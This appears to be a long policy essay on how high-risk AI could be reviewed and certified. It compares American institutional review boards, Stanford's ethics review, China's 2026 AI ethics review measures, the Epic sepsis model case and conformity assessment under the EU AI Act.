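Written reasons should identify the version reviewed, the deciding evidence and any dissent. They also prevent executives from misreporting a decision. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. If the safety board had sent its decisions straight to the directors, they would have known at once which enhancements it had approved.

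If the committee refuses approval, the agency should be able to appeal to people who took no part in the refusal, on the ground that the committee made a factual error, treated the agency unfairly or ignored new evidence. The refusal should stay in force during the appeal. Claimants' organisations need the same right to appeal against an approval, because if only the agency can appeal, a committee that wants to avoid being overturned will learn to approve. Neither kind of appeal replaces a claimant's right to challenge the decision on their own payment.

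The agency should publish decisions and error rates, but it can withhold the signals the tool looks for, since fraudsters would use them to avoid detection. A vendor may try to use this exception to hide anything embarrassing, so the committee, not the vendor, should decide what to withhold and set a date for reconsidering it.

An override needs the most publicity. The ministerial direction in British central government is a useful precedent. If a department's most senior official believes that planned spending is improper or poor value, the official can ask the minister for a written order to proceed. The official then carries it out, the minister takes responsibility, and the government normally publishes the exchange. A minister who overrode the committee on the fraud tool could likewise be required to sign a public statement naming the risk and the reason for accepting it. Some ministers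 would drop the tool rather than sign. The record would also help others check the committee's judgment. If ministers override ten refusals and none of the ten tools does any harm, the committee is probably blocking too much.

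## Ethics committees whose approval the law requires

American law has required binding ethics review of some research on people for half a century. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, two years after an Associated Press article exposed the Tuskegee study. From 1932 the US Public Health Service had followed hundreds of African American men, some of them with syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis until after the article appeared. The Act requires institutions that want federal money for medical or behavioural research on people to have an institutional review board (IRB) examine the risks. The United States had about 2,300 active boards in 2021, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which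 investigates federal programmes for Congress.

### What an American board can stop

The main federal rules are in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. It can also suspend a study if the researchers break its conditions or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. Officials of the university or hospital may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused. The board therefore has a full veto, which few of the company committees have.

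A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody with no other tie to the institution. More than half the members must attend a meeting, and a study needs the votes of more than half of those present. A five-person board can therefore meet with three members and approve a study with two votes, even if the outside member is absent. One experienced member can approve a low-risk study alone, but only the full board can reject it.

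The rules cover research that the federal government conducts or funds, and the FDA has similar rules for trials of the drugs and devices it regulates. Much of what AI companies do to their users falls outside both. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether their moods would change. Cornell University's ethics board decided that it did not have to review the study, because the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results.

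The rules also exempt federal studies of public benefit programmes, including studies of how people obtain benefits, if the agency lists the project publicly before it starts. An American agency could therefore probably try out a fraud-detection tool on claimants without any ethics board's approval.

### Harm to people outside the study

A board must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks to their subjects and that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. But HHS tells boards not to count among those risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

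Most of what worries people about AI happens after the research is over, to people who took no part in it. If a university laboratory photographs 200 volunteers to build a better face-matching system, the ethics board can ask whether the volunteers understood what they were agreeing to and who will have access to the pictures. It is not supposed to refuse approval on the grounds that police may later use the system on a whole city, or to refuse a study of a triage tool because hospitals might respond by cutting nursing posts. If researchers train a model only on anonymous records or public text, the project may have no human subjects in the legal sense, and then no board reviews it.

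The restriction on considering long-range effects is reasonable. A study of welfare payments might persuade politicians to cut them, and a board that could refuse the study for that reason would be making a political decision. Board members also have no special talent for predicting what others will do with a finding. The argument is weaker for AI, because a laboratory can put a model online the day it is finished. Misuse the following week is hardly a long-range effect, but boards have little reason to test whether the rule lets them consider it.

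### Different answers to the same study

When several hospitals take part in one study, their boards sometimes disagree about what it requires. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed the same quality-improvement study through 14 boards. Twelve used the quick procedure and two reviewed it at a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent. Local policies may explain some of these differences.

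The boards took an average of 14 days to approve it, after the researchers at each site had taken an average of 45 days to submit it. Patel and colleagues attributed the time before submission partly to unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the rules. Approval times counted from the day of submission therefore leave out some of the delay that review causes.

Other studies found longer waits. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports a median of 38.5 days to a final decision for two protocols, with a range of 0 to 139. *IRB challenges in multisite studies*, an Irish case report, cites an estimate that multiple reviews delayed one national study by six to eight months. In a RAND survey of 263 American boards, which GAO cites, reviews that needed a full meeting took about 25 days at government boards and 44 at university ones.

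Since 2020, most federally funded studies that run at several American sites have had to rely on one ethics board. This prevents boards at different sites from disagreeing about a study, but if the one board misses a danger, there is no second board to catch it and the study goes ahead at every site.

What boards discuss may matter more than how long they take. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 per cent of reviews. Half the reviews did not compare risks and benefits, although the rules make that comparison central. Among reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, 21 per cent did not address ways to reduce the risk.

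Members may have considered these things beforehand and found nothing to raise, so the figures probably overstate the neglect. Still, correcting a consent form is easier than judging a risk, and an AI committee could also easily spend its meetings improving the wording of a model's documentation rather than assessing the model's risks.

### Boards that compete for business

Researchers can sometimes get approval from an independent board, which reviews studies for a fee, instead of from a board at their own institution. In 2008, GAO investigators began testing whether a dishonest company could exploit this system. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that they had invented a medical device for women recovering from surgery, a company to make it and a researcher with a forged medical licence. They sent their study plan to three independent boards, chosen because their initial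 paperwork was light.

One board unanimously approved the plan after minor edits. It called the plan "probably very safe" in its minutes and never checked the company's false claim that the FDA had cleared the device. The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one of these boards called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". ProPublica identified the approving board as Coast IRB, which said it was reforming its review and later closed.

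The investigators also set up a fake board that had a mailbox instead of an office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the fake board and approved the fake device company's application for the status that institutions need to receive federal research money.

Three boards are far too few to estimate the rate of false approvals, but the test shows the danger of letting applicants choose their reviewer, because the device company needed only one approval. If each board has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study, and they err independently, a company that can try five boards has a 41 per cent chance of getting it approved (1 − 0.9⁵). A rule that the first refusal binds every other board would remove that advantage. But without an appeal,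 an honest researcher would be bound by one board's mistaken refusal.

GAO found that independent boards' share of reviews in FDA data on drug trials rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, did about 92 per cent of the independent boards' reviews in 2021, or roughly 44 per cent of all reviews in the data. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pressure for profit or speed might make such boards less attentive to harm. Some also saw benefits, such as better-trained staff.

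Speed alone is poor evidence of carelessness. Four independent boards told GAO that they began reviews about a week after submission, compared with three to eight weeks at three boards attached to institutions. Independent boards often meet several times a week and pay their members, while university boards depend largely on volunteers with other jobs. University boards also have a conflict of interest, because the university that employs their members wants the grant. Some institutions therefore bar officials who raise research money from sitting on the board.

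Federal inspectors visit few boards of either kind. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the health department's own office aims for three or four routine inspections a year. According to *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a brief from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that wants closer supervision, the agencies rely largely on boards to report their own violations. In 2024 the FDA told GAO that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it had selected for inspection. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

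### Whether the boards prevent harm

Almost 50 years after review became compulsory, GAO found that neither federal agency had assessed how well boards protect people. Researchers have no validated way to measure this. The sponsor, the hospital and the doctors running the trial also protect participants, so when a study goes well, nobody can tell which protection to credit.

An ethics board's failures are easier to see than its successes, because nobody can identify a person who lived because a board refused a study. Kutz described a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board had not made sure that participants heard about them.

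Two critics conclude that the system does more harm than good. Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that research seldom injures people seriously, while boards delay work that would save lives. He also argues that boards decide without clear rules or precedents and that their decisions are not open to a proper appeal. Simon Whitney, a physician and ethicist, makes a similar case in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023).

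They both point to a project in Michigan's intensive care units, where doctors used a short checklist when inserting catheters and bloodstream infections fell by as much as two-thirds. In 2007 federal regulators objected that the project had not been properly reviewed, and data collection stopped for some months. The example is stronger evidence against the regulators than against the board at Johns Hopkins University, which had exempted the project. But a board that has seen regulators punish leniency has a reason to be stricter with later projects.

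Whitney and Schneider have also proposed a way to estimate the number of lives lost to delay. The simplest version is to multiply the number of lives a treatment will save each year by the length of the delay in years. If a treatment will save 1,000 people a year and review holds it up for 36 days, about 100 people die who would have lived. This estimate is right only if the study succeeds and review, not recruitment or manufacturing, determines when patients get the treatment. It also has to be compared with the number of deaths that review prevents, for which nobody has a figure.

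Defenders say the critics overlook the benefits boards bring without rejecting any study. A researcher who knows that outsiders will read the plan may drop a dangerous procedure before submitting it. The philosopher Alex John London adds that researchers all depend on the same public trust. One scandal can make people unwilling to volunteer for any study, so careful researchers benefit from a check on careless ones. Both effects are plausible, but they are as hard to measure as the harm that boards prevent directly.

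The case for cutting duplicate and low-risk review is therefore stronger than the case for abolishing boards. Federal regulators no longer require yearly review of many low-risk studies. The critics' point that research seldom does serious harm is weaker for AI, because a released model can harm far more people than a medical trial enrols.

### Stanford's review of harm to society

Stanford University started its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover some of the harms that federal boards leave out. The review began with an AI grant programme, and Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, published an account of its first year in 2021. Applicants wrote a statement about their project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and said how they would reduce them. After the grant programme had picked proposals to fund, professors from several fields read the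 statements. If they had concerns, they discussed them with the researchers until they were satisfied. The university released the money only after this process was complete.

The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, misuse of the results, and people missing from the data. In a survey, 58 per cent of researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure runs from 37 to 77 per cent. The researchers were also judging a process run by colleagues at their own university, which had just funded them. It is not known whether the projects did less harm afterwards.

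Withholding money worked well because researchers could still easily change their plans at that stage. Stanford later extended the review beyond AI, for example to environmental research. But the review depends on the grant, so a laboratory with company funding could run the same project without the panel's approval. The panel also had no power over what anyone did with a finished system.

### China's review of AI research

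China has gone further than Stanford or Washington by legally requiring ethics review of AI research that raises certain risks, regardless of who funds it. General measures for all of science took effect in December 2023 and are available in English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Ten government bodies adopted separate trial measures for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. The AI measures took effect when issued, and the 2023 measures still apply to anything they do not cover.

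China's new rules on AI ethics review refer back to the 2023 measures, which require a committee only where an organisation's AI research involves ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations may set one up. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with a full translation, overstates the requirement by describing committees as compulsory for every university, research institute and company that develops AI. An organisation with no committee, or an inadequate one, must send any project that needs review to an outside service centre. Provincial authorities and ministries can establish these centres, which also train staff and give advice.

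Review is compulsory for AI research and development that may endanger human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to build the emergency triage tool. It would go through these steps:

1. The project leader applies to the company's committee with a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow the rules. The plan covers the algorithm, the sources of data, the tests and the intended users. The risk assessment has to include an emergency plan.
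2. The committee decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. Two members can handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, but any negative opinion sends it to a full meeting of at least five.
3. Within 30 days of accepting the application, the committee approves the project, refuses it, or asks for changes and reviews it again. It can take longer over complex cases.
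4. If the company objects, it has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are good, the committee decides again within seven working days.

The risk assessment must cover harm from the expected use of the technology, which American boards are told to leave aside. The committee must also ask whether the project has social value, whether users can intervene in how the system operates, and whether the developers have taken steps against bias and "algorithmic exploitation". A delivery company's software, for example, might exploit riders by setting them impossible deadlines.

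Under the 2023 measures, a committee has at least seven members, and any decision needs the votes of two-thirds of those present. If seven attend and split four to three, they can neither approve nor refuse the project. It then may not start, because it lacks approval, and nobody has to give the applicant a reason.

Three kinds of project need a second review by experts: human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision systems for situations that put safety or health at risk. The triage tool would probably belong to the last group if it moved patients up the queue by itself, but perhaps not if a nurse approved each change.

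For these projects, a provincial authority or a ministry appoints a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the committee that did the first review. Two-thirds of the whole panel must vote for approval, and the committee must base its final decision on the panel's opinion, so in practice the state's experts can veto the riskiest work.

The exemption from expert review could be large. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* explains that a project may skip this step if existing rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media already impose ethics requirements. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, sees this as avoiding duplicate work. But as a result, expert panels may never review some of the systems best able to influence public opinion.

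After approving a project, the committee must review it again at least every 12 months as a rule, or every six months if it is on the high-risk list, and can suspend or end it. In a public emergency, the committee should finish an urgent review within 72 hours. The 2023 measures forbid using an emergency as an excuse for lower standards.

The 2026 measures set no fines. Punishment comes under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, so the penalty for skipping review depends on which of those laws the company has also broken. The 2023 measures list the offences, which include forging an approval, starting without one, going beyond its terms and obstructing a committee. He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, had used forged ethics papers, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Employers have the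 main responsibility for investigating their own staff, but higher authorities take over when the suspect is the organisation itself or one of its leaders.

### Employers, the state and the missing refusals

The company that wants to build the triage tool also sets up the committee that can refuse it. The 2023 measures require some members from other organisations but give no minimum number. Members serve for up to five years and may be reappointed without limit. The company is formally required to supply staff, an office and money, and to protect the committee's independence. American boards have much the same weakness, since they need only one outside member. The Chinese expert panels partly remedy this for high-risk work, because the company does not choose them.

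The panels answer to the government. In CSET's translation, they weigh the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science along with the ethical risks. The introduction to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the August 2025 draft, describes the committees as confirming that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The final text also lists public order among the things that AI research might endanger.

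Official values can strengthen a committee against its employer. Members who object to software that overworks delivery riders can cite a criterion that ten government bodies have endorsed. They are in a much weaker position if the police want a system that predicts protests. The criteria include privacy and fairness, which a member could raise, but they also include public order. The government that wants the system also appoints the experts who would hear the case.

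No refusal of an AI project under either set of measures seems to have become public, though a record of refusals would help to show how committees handle such conflicts. Organisations must file yearly reports on their committees' work with a national platform, but the measures do not require them to publish individual decisions. Review is also at an early stage. In May 2026 the industry ministry was only starting a pilot programme, in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, to work out how review should operate (Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026)).

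Even a published count would be hard to interpret. A committee that never refuses may be approving plans without scrutiny, or it may have persuaded researchers to fix their plans first, as Stanford's panel tried to do. A better test could be to send committees invented applications, as GAO did with its fake device. A ministry could send some with a serious hidden flaw and some that are harmless, and count how many of each the committees approve.

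## Certification before critical use: the argument and the procedure

A certifier has a narrower job than an ethics committee, because it only checks whether one version of one product meets a published standard. Supporters of compulsory certification argue that hospitals, police forces and power companies cannot make this check themselves, and that sellers should have to prove a system safe before anyone depends on it.

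### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

Suppose a hospital wants an alarm for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software reads patients' records every few minutes and warns staff about those who seem to be developing it. The vendor supplies accuracy figures, but they come from other hospitals' patients, and the formula is a trade secret. To check the figures, the hospital would have to run the alarm silently for months while doctors worked out which patients had sepsis. A university hospital with a research department can do that, but a rural hospital with two people in IT can't, and its patients probably don't know the alarm exists.

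Buyers who can't tell a good alarm from a poor one have little reason to pay extra for the good one, so a vendor that spends a year on testing may lose sales to one that doesn't. A certificate gives the careful vendor evidence to show buyers. Certification can also spare hospitals from repeating the same test. If a proper test costs $200,000 (an invented figure) and 500 hospitals each run one, they spend $100 million, when a single certifier might have done the job for $200,000.

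Even a buyer with plenty of data may not look for the errors that hurt other people. A bank soon notices if its credit-scoring software approves people who then fail to repay. It does not find out which rejected applicants would have repaid, because it never lent to them. The error hurts those applicants, and they have no way to test the software.

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, the American lawyer Tutt (2016) proposed a federal agency to regulate complex algorithms because he thought criminal law and lawsuits would be inadequate. For the riskiest algorithms, such as those that steer self-driving cars, the agency could forbid sales until the maker had proved in trials that the product was safe and worked. Tutt expected opposition, but pointed out that the FDA had also met opposition at first and had gained broader powers after several serious tragedies.

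The law professors Malgieri and Pasquale would shift the burden of proof further. *From Transparency to Justification* (2022) proposes that the law presume a high-risk model unlawful until its developer shows that it is not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. Their *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023) argues for licences on the ground that regulators have mostly acted only after harm was done, although many of the harms were foreseeable and the victims had few ways to get redress. It is fair to make the developer pay for the evidence, because the developer has the data and expects the profit. But a developer can't prove that its product is "not unfair" until somebody decides what fairness means for, say, a credit score. Malgieri and Pasquale admit that their presumption may not seem workable yet, and would start with the most troubling practices of the largest firms.

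Requiring approval before sale also gives companies a stronger motive to comply than fines do. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that a drug company earns nothing from a drug until the regulator approves it, while rich technology companies often build fines into their yearly budgets. The institute, which is critical of the industry, warns in *Why an independent agency, and why the FDA* that an approval system for AI could decline into "check-box certification" and distract regulators from the powers they already have.

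### The Epic sepsis model

American hospitals have relied on the maker's claims when buying a sepsis alarm. Around 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for more than half of American hospitals and health systems, added a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals turned it on. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the model did not have to go through FDA review, and nobody had a formal system for monitoring it across hospitals.

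Epic had built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Its information sheet listed an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In June 2021, about three years after the release, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported a test on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, which found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert level examined, the model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183, or 7 per cent, whom doctors had not already treated with antibiotics in time, according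 to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Even health technology writers can misread such results. McNemar, in *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, took the 0.63 to mean that the model identified people at risk 63 per cent of the time, about twice the share it caught.

Epic and the Michigan team had measured different things, and Epic's figures were not false. One of the Michigan researchers acknowledged the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had defined sepsis by hospital billing codes, which do not always match the time when a patient first falls ill, while the Michigan team used clinical signs. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said of Epic's tool, "It's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already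 doing" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2021).

A later Michigan study supports his point. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model was 87 per cent accurate when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture. A doctor who orders that test already suspects an infection, so a model that is accurate only after the order is of little use to her.

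In response to the 2021 study, Epic said the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning "that organizations need to do before deployment". If so, Epic was relying on each hospital to check whether the product worked there. However, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

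Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, and released it in 2022. The study therefore can't have prompted the redesign, though it may have influenced it. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, in place of billing codes. It is also a different type of model, and each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients.

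The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the new one beforehand. The new version's area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own tests, while the old version's was between 0.65 and 0.84. False alarms remain common. When the alarm was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis patients, only 13 to 26 per cent of the people it flagged had sepsis. The study did not examine whether fewer patients died. It is also unclear how many patients the first version harmed, if any, because nurses and doctors were watching for sepsis too.

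In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic's own count showed 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version and more than 100 organisations still using the old one. Some may have good local results with the old version, because its accuracy has varied widely between hospitals, but no one had the authority to make the others stop using it.

Certification would not automatically have caught the problem in 2018. If the standard had accepted billing codes as proof of sepsis, Epic's model would probably have passed with accurate documentation, and the certificate would have reassured hospitals. A standard that required testing predictions made before treatment, on patients from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, would have exposed the weakness before hundreds of hospitals relied on the model.

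### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Tutt and others take drug approval as their model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, examine why drug approval works and doubt that it would transfer easily to frontier models. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The tests and the veto depend on each other. The company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator probably wants more proof than the company does. The company also behaves well because new drugs earn more than old ones, and it will need the same regulator's approval for its next drug.

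Drug regulators have several advantages. A drug is a definite molecule, the company behind it is known, and a clinical trial is hard to hide. Doctors have spent decades studying the common ways a drug can hurt people, such as liver damage, so regulators know what to look for and can estimate how likely it is. Insurers and pharmacies make it hard to sell an unapproved drug in large quantities.

Carpenter and Ezell find that most of this is missing or uncertain for frontier AI. Other companies can retrain a model or build it into new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Some possible harms have never happened, so no one can estimate their probability. An unreleased model can still be stolen and run, whereas a failed drug sits harmlessly on a shelf. If training becomes cheap, small laboratories may build powerful models without a regulator noticing, although the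 huge computing power that frontier training needs could reveal them. They think that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could reduce these problems.

Their doubts apply much less to software with one critical use. A sepsis alarm has a known maker and a stated purpose, and hospitals can count the patients it misses. The comparison with a molecule fails for a different reason, because a pill is the same in every hospital, while Epic's second version is tuned separately for each system that installs it. An alert threshold of 14 out of 100 caught 60 per cent of sepsis patients at Michigan, but the threshold that caught the same share at Emory Healthcare in Georgia was 37. Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's setting. A single national certificate for such a product can cover the tuning method, but each hospital still has to check the result.

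### From the standard to the suspended certificate

Certification starts with a standard that defines "safe enough" in terms an assessor can check. A standard for sepsis alarms might require an alarm to flag at least 60 per cent of patients with sepsis before they meet the clinical criteria, and to flag no more than five people wrongly for each one it flags correctly. By the published figures, Epic's first version would fail this invented standard at all four health systems in the 2026 study. The second version would pass at three and fail at Michigan, where it flagged almost seven people wrongly for each patient with sepsis. The drafters must therefore decide whether a product has to pass everywhere or only on average.

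The vendor then applies to an assessor that an accreditor or a public authority has found competent and independent. Competence in one field does not carry over to another, so an assessor qualified to assess emotion recognition may know nothing about medical alarms. The EU now has a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess, with separate entries for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, and further codes for the underlying technology.

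The vendor submits a technical file with its application, describing what the alarm is for, how the developers built it, where the data came from, how the alarm performed in tests, what staff must do when it goes off, and how the vendor will monitor it after sale. For an alarm like Epic's, the file should also state that the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 per cent of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave them out of the accuracy figures.

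Next the assessor examines both the product and the company. Under *Annex VII* of the EU AI Act, for example, the outside assessor, called a notified body, reviews the maker's quality management system, the written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products, and then the technical file. It can get full access to the training and test data if needed. It can demand further tests if the evidence is insufficient, and must run its own if it is not satisfied with the maker's tests. It can examine the trained model itself only after exhausting other reasonable ways of checking. If the fault lies in the training data, the maker must retrain the system before applying again.

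If the product passes, the assessor issues a certificate with limits. For the sepsis alarm, the certificate might cover one numbered version, for adult patients only, in hospitals that have tuned it on their own records and checked the cut-off. A hospital that used the alarm on children would be using an uncertified system. Vague limits let the vendor sell to more buyers but leave hospitals unsure what the assessor tested.

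Surveillance then continues for as long as the certificate is valid. The assessor audits the vendor periodically, and the vendor reports serious failures and keeps measuring accuracy. This stage is easy to neglect because the vendor already has its approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to. An AI certifier could avoid some of this neglect by issuing a short-term certificate and renewing it only when the follow-up results arrive.

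The last step is to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate of a product that no longer meets the standard. For organisations still using Epic's old version, stopping overnight might do more harm than keeping a mediocre alarm for a few more weeks, so a certifier needs to be able to set a deadline as well as order an immediate stop.

### Which systems need an outside assessor in the EU

Few of the systems that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk will have to go through that procedure. A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, justice and elections. It is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs outside assessment under EU product law, such as many medical devices and lifts. The maker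 of a system with a listed use can decide that it poses no significant risk, but must then record its reasons, register the system, and show the authorities those reasons if they ask.

Under Article 43 of the Act, the maker assesses its own system, without a notified body, for every Annex III use except biometrics. Following Annex VI, it checks its quality management system, examines its technical file, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration that the system complies.

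| System | Who assesses it before use | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, exams, credit, benefits, power and water supply, most police and border tools | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, if the maker has fully applied official EU standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems without such standards | A notified body, or a public authority if the users are police, immigration or asylum services | 2 December 2027 |
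| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars, trains, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the sector's own law requires | Set by the sector's law; 2 August 2028 for machinery |

The company that sells a benefits agency its fraud-detection tool will therefore probably assess the tool itself, as will the maker of software that keeps a power grid stable. A face-recognition company needs an outside assessor only until the EU publishes suitable standards and the company applies them. Some product makers can also avoid a notified body. If a product law lets them assess their own products when they follow official standards, they can still do so for products containing high-risk AI, as long as they also follow official standards for all the AI requirements.

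The triage tool for emergency departments falls into both groups, since Annex III lists emergency triage and the tool would probably count as a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the maker to follow the rules for medical devices, which usually require assessment by a notified body. The amendment's article on dates does not address products in both groups, so a cautious maker would prepare for the earlier date.

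Under self-assessment, the maker has to produce a file that inspectors can demand later, and false statements in it can lead to fines. EU lawmakers limited outside assessment partly because certifiers had little experience with AI, and they described the limit as suitable for an initial phase. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies exist.

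Still, self-assessment leaves out the main thing supporters of certification want, because the law puts the burden of proof on the maker but also lets the maker decide whether it has met that burden. By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, this is not approval regulation, since no regulator sees the test results before the product goes on sale. Epic could have completed such a self-assessment in good faith in 2018, using its billing codes.

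### Expiry, updates and emergencies

A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for AI in a regulated product. The maker can renew it for equally long periods after a reassessment. Four years is a long time for software that its maker may update every month. A self-assessed system has no certificate to expire, but its maker must keep monitoring it.

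Updates therefore matter more than expiry. If a maker substantially modifies a system, it has to go through a new assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act does not count changes as substantial if the maker planned them and described them in the file at the first assessment. A sepsis alarm could therefore be retuned at each hospital under one certificate if the maker had specified how the tuning works and what results would be acceptable. A switch from billing codes to a clinical definition, combined with a new type of model, would almost certainly need a new assessment.

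Article 46 of the Act also lets a national authority temporarily allow a system into use before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security, the protection of people's lives and health, or the protection of key infrastructure. The assessment must continue in the meantime. After a storm, for example, a power company could get permission to use software that keeps a damaged grid stable before the maker had finished its assessment. This exception does not cover AI in medical devices and similar products, which are subject only to the exceptions in the product laws.

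In an urgent case, such as a specific and imminent threat to someone's life, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission if they apply for it during or soon after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. Discarding the results does little for someone whom police have already arrested because of a match. A police force might also come to call many cases urgent. A public count of how often forces had used this exception, and how many of their late applications had been refused, would show whether they were overusing it.

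### The postponement of 2026

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake this for a general pause, because other parts of the Act still apply.

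The regulation's preamble cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems as the causes. The shortage of standards affects self-assessment as much as outside assessment. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU officially publishes them. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without one, each company has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means, and an inspector may later disagree. While companies waited for the standards, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, could offer them only non-binding advice in its *Conformity assessment guideline*.

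The amendment is also meant to increase the supply of assessors. A body that applies for authorisation under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can make a single application if the product law allows it. Bodies already authorised under product laws can assess AI requirements for the time being, if someone has checked that they meet certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for full authorisation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin. National authorities will have little time if many apply just before the deadline.

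It was reasonable to postpone duties that companies had no agreed way to fulfil. Without standards, assessors would have had to invent their own, and a maker could have looked for the most lenient assessor. But the duties will now begin on fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between another delay and a year or more of guesswork.

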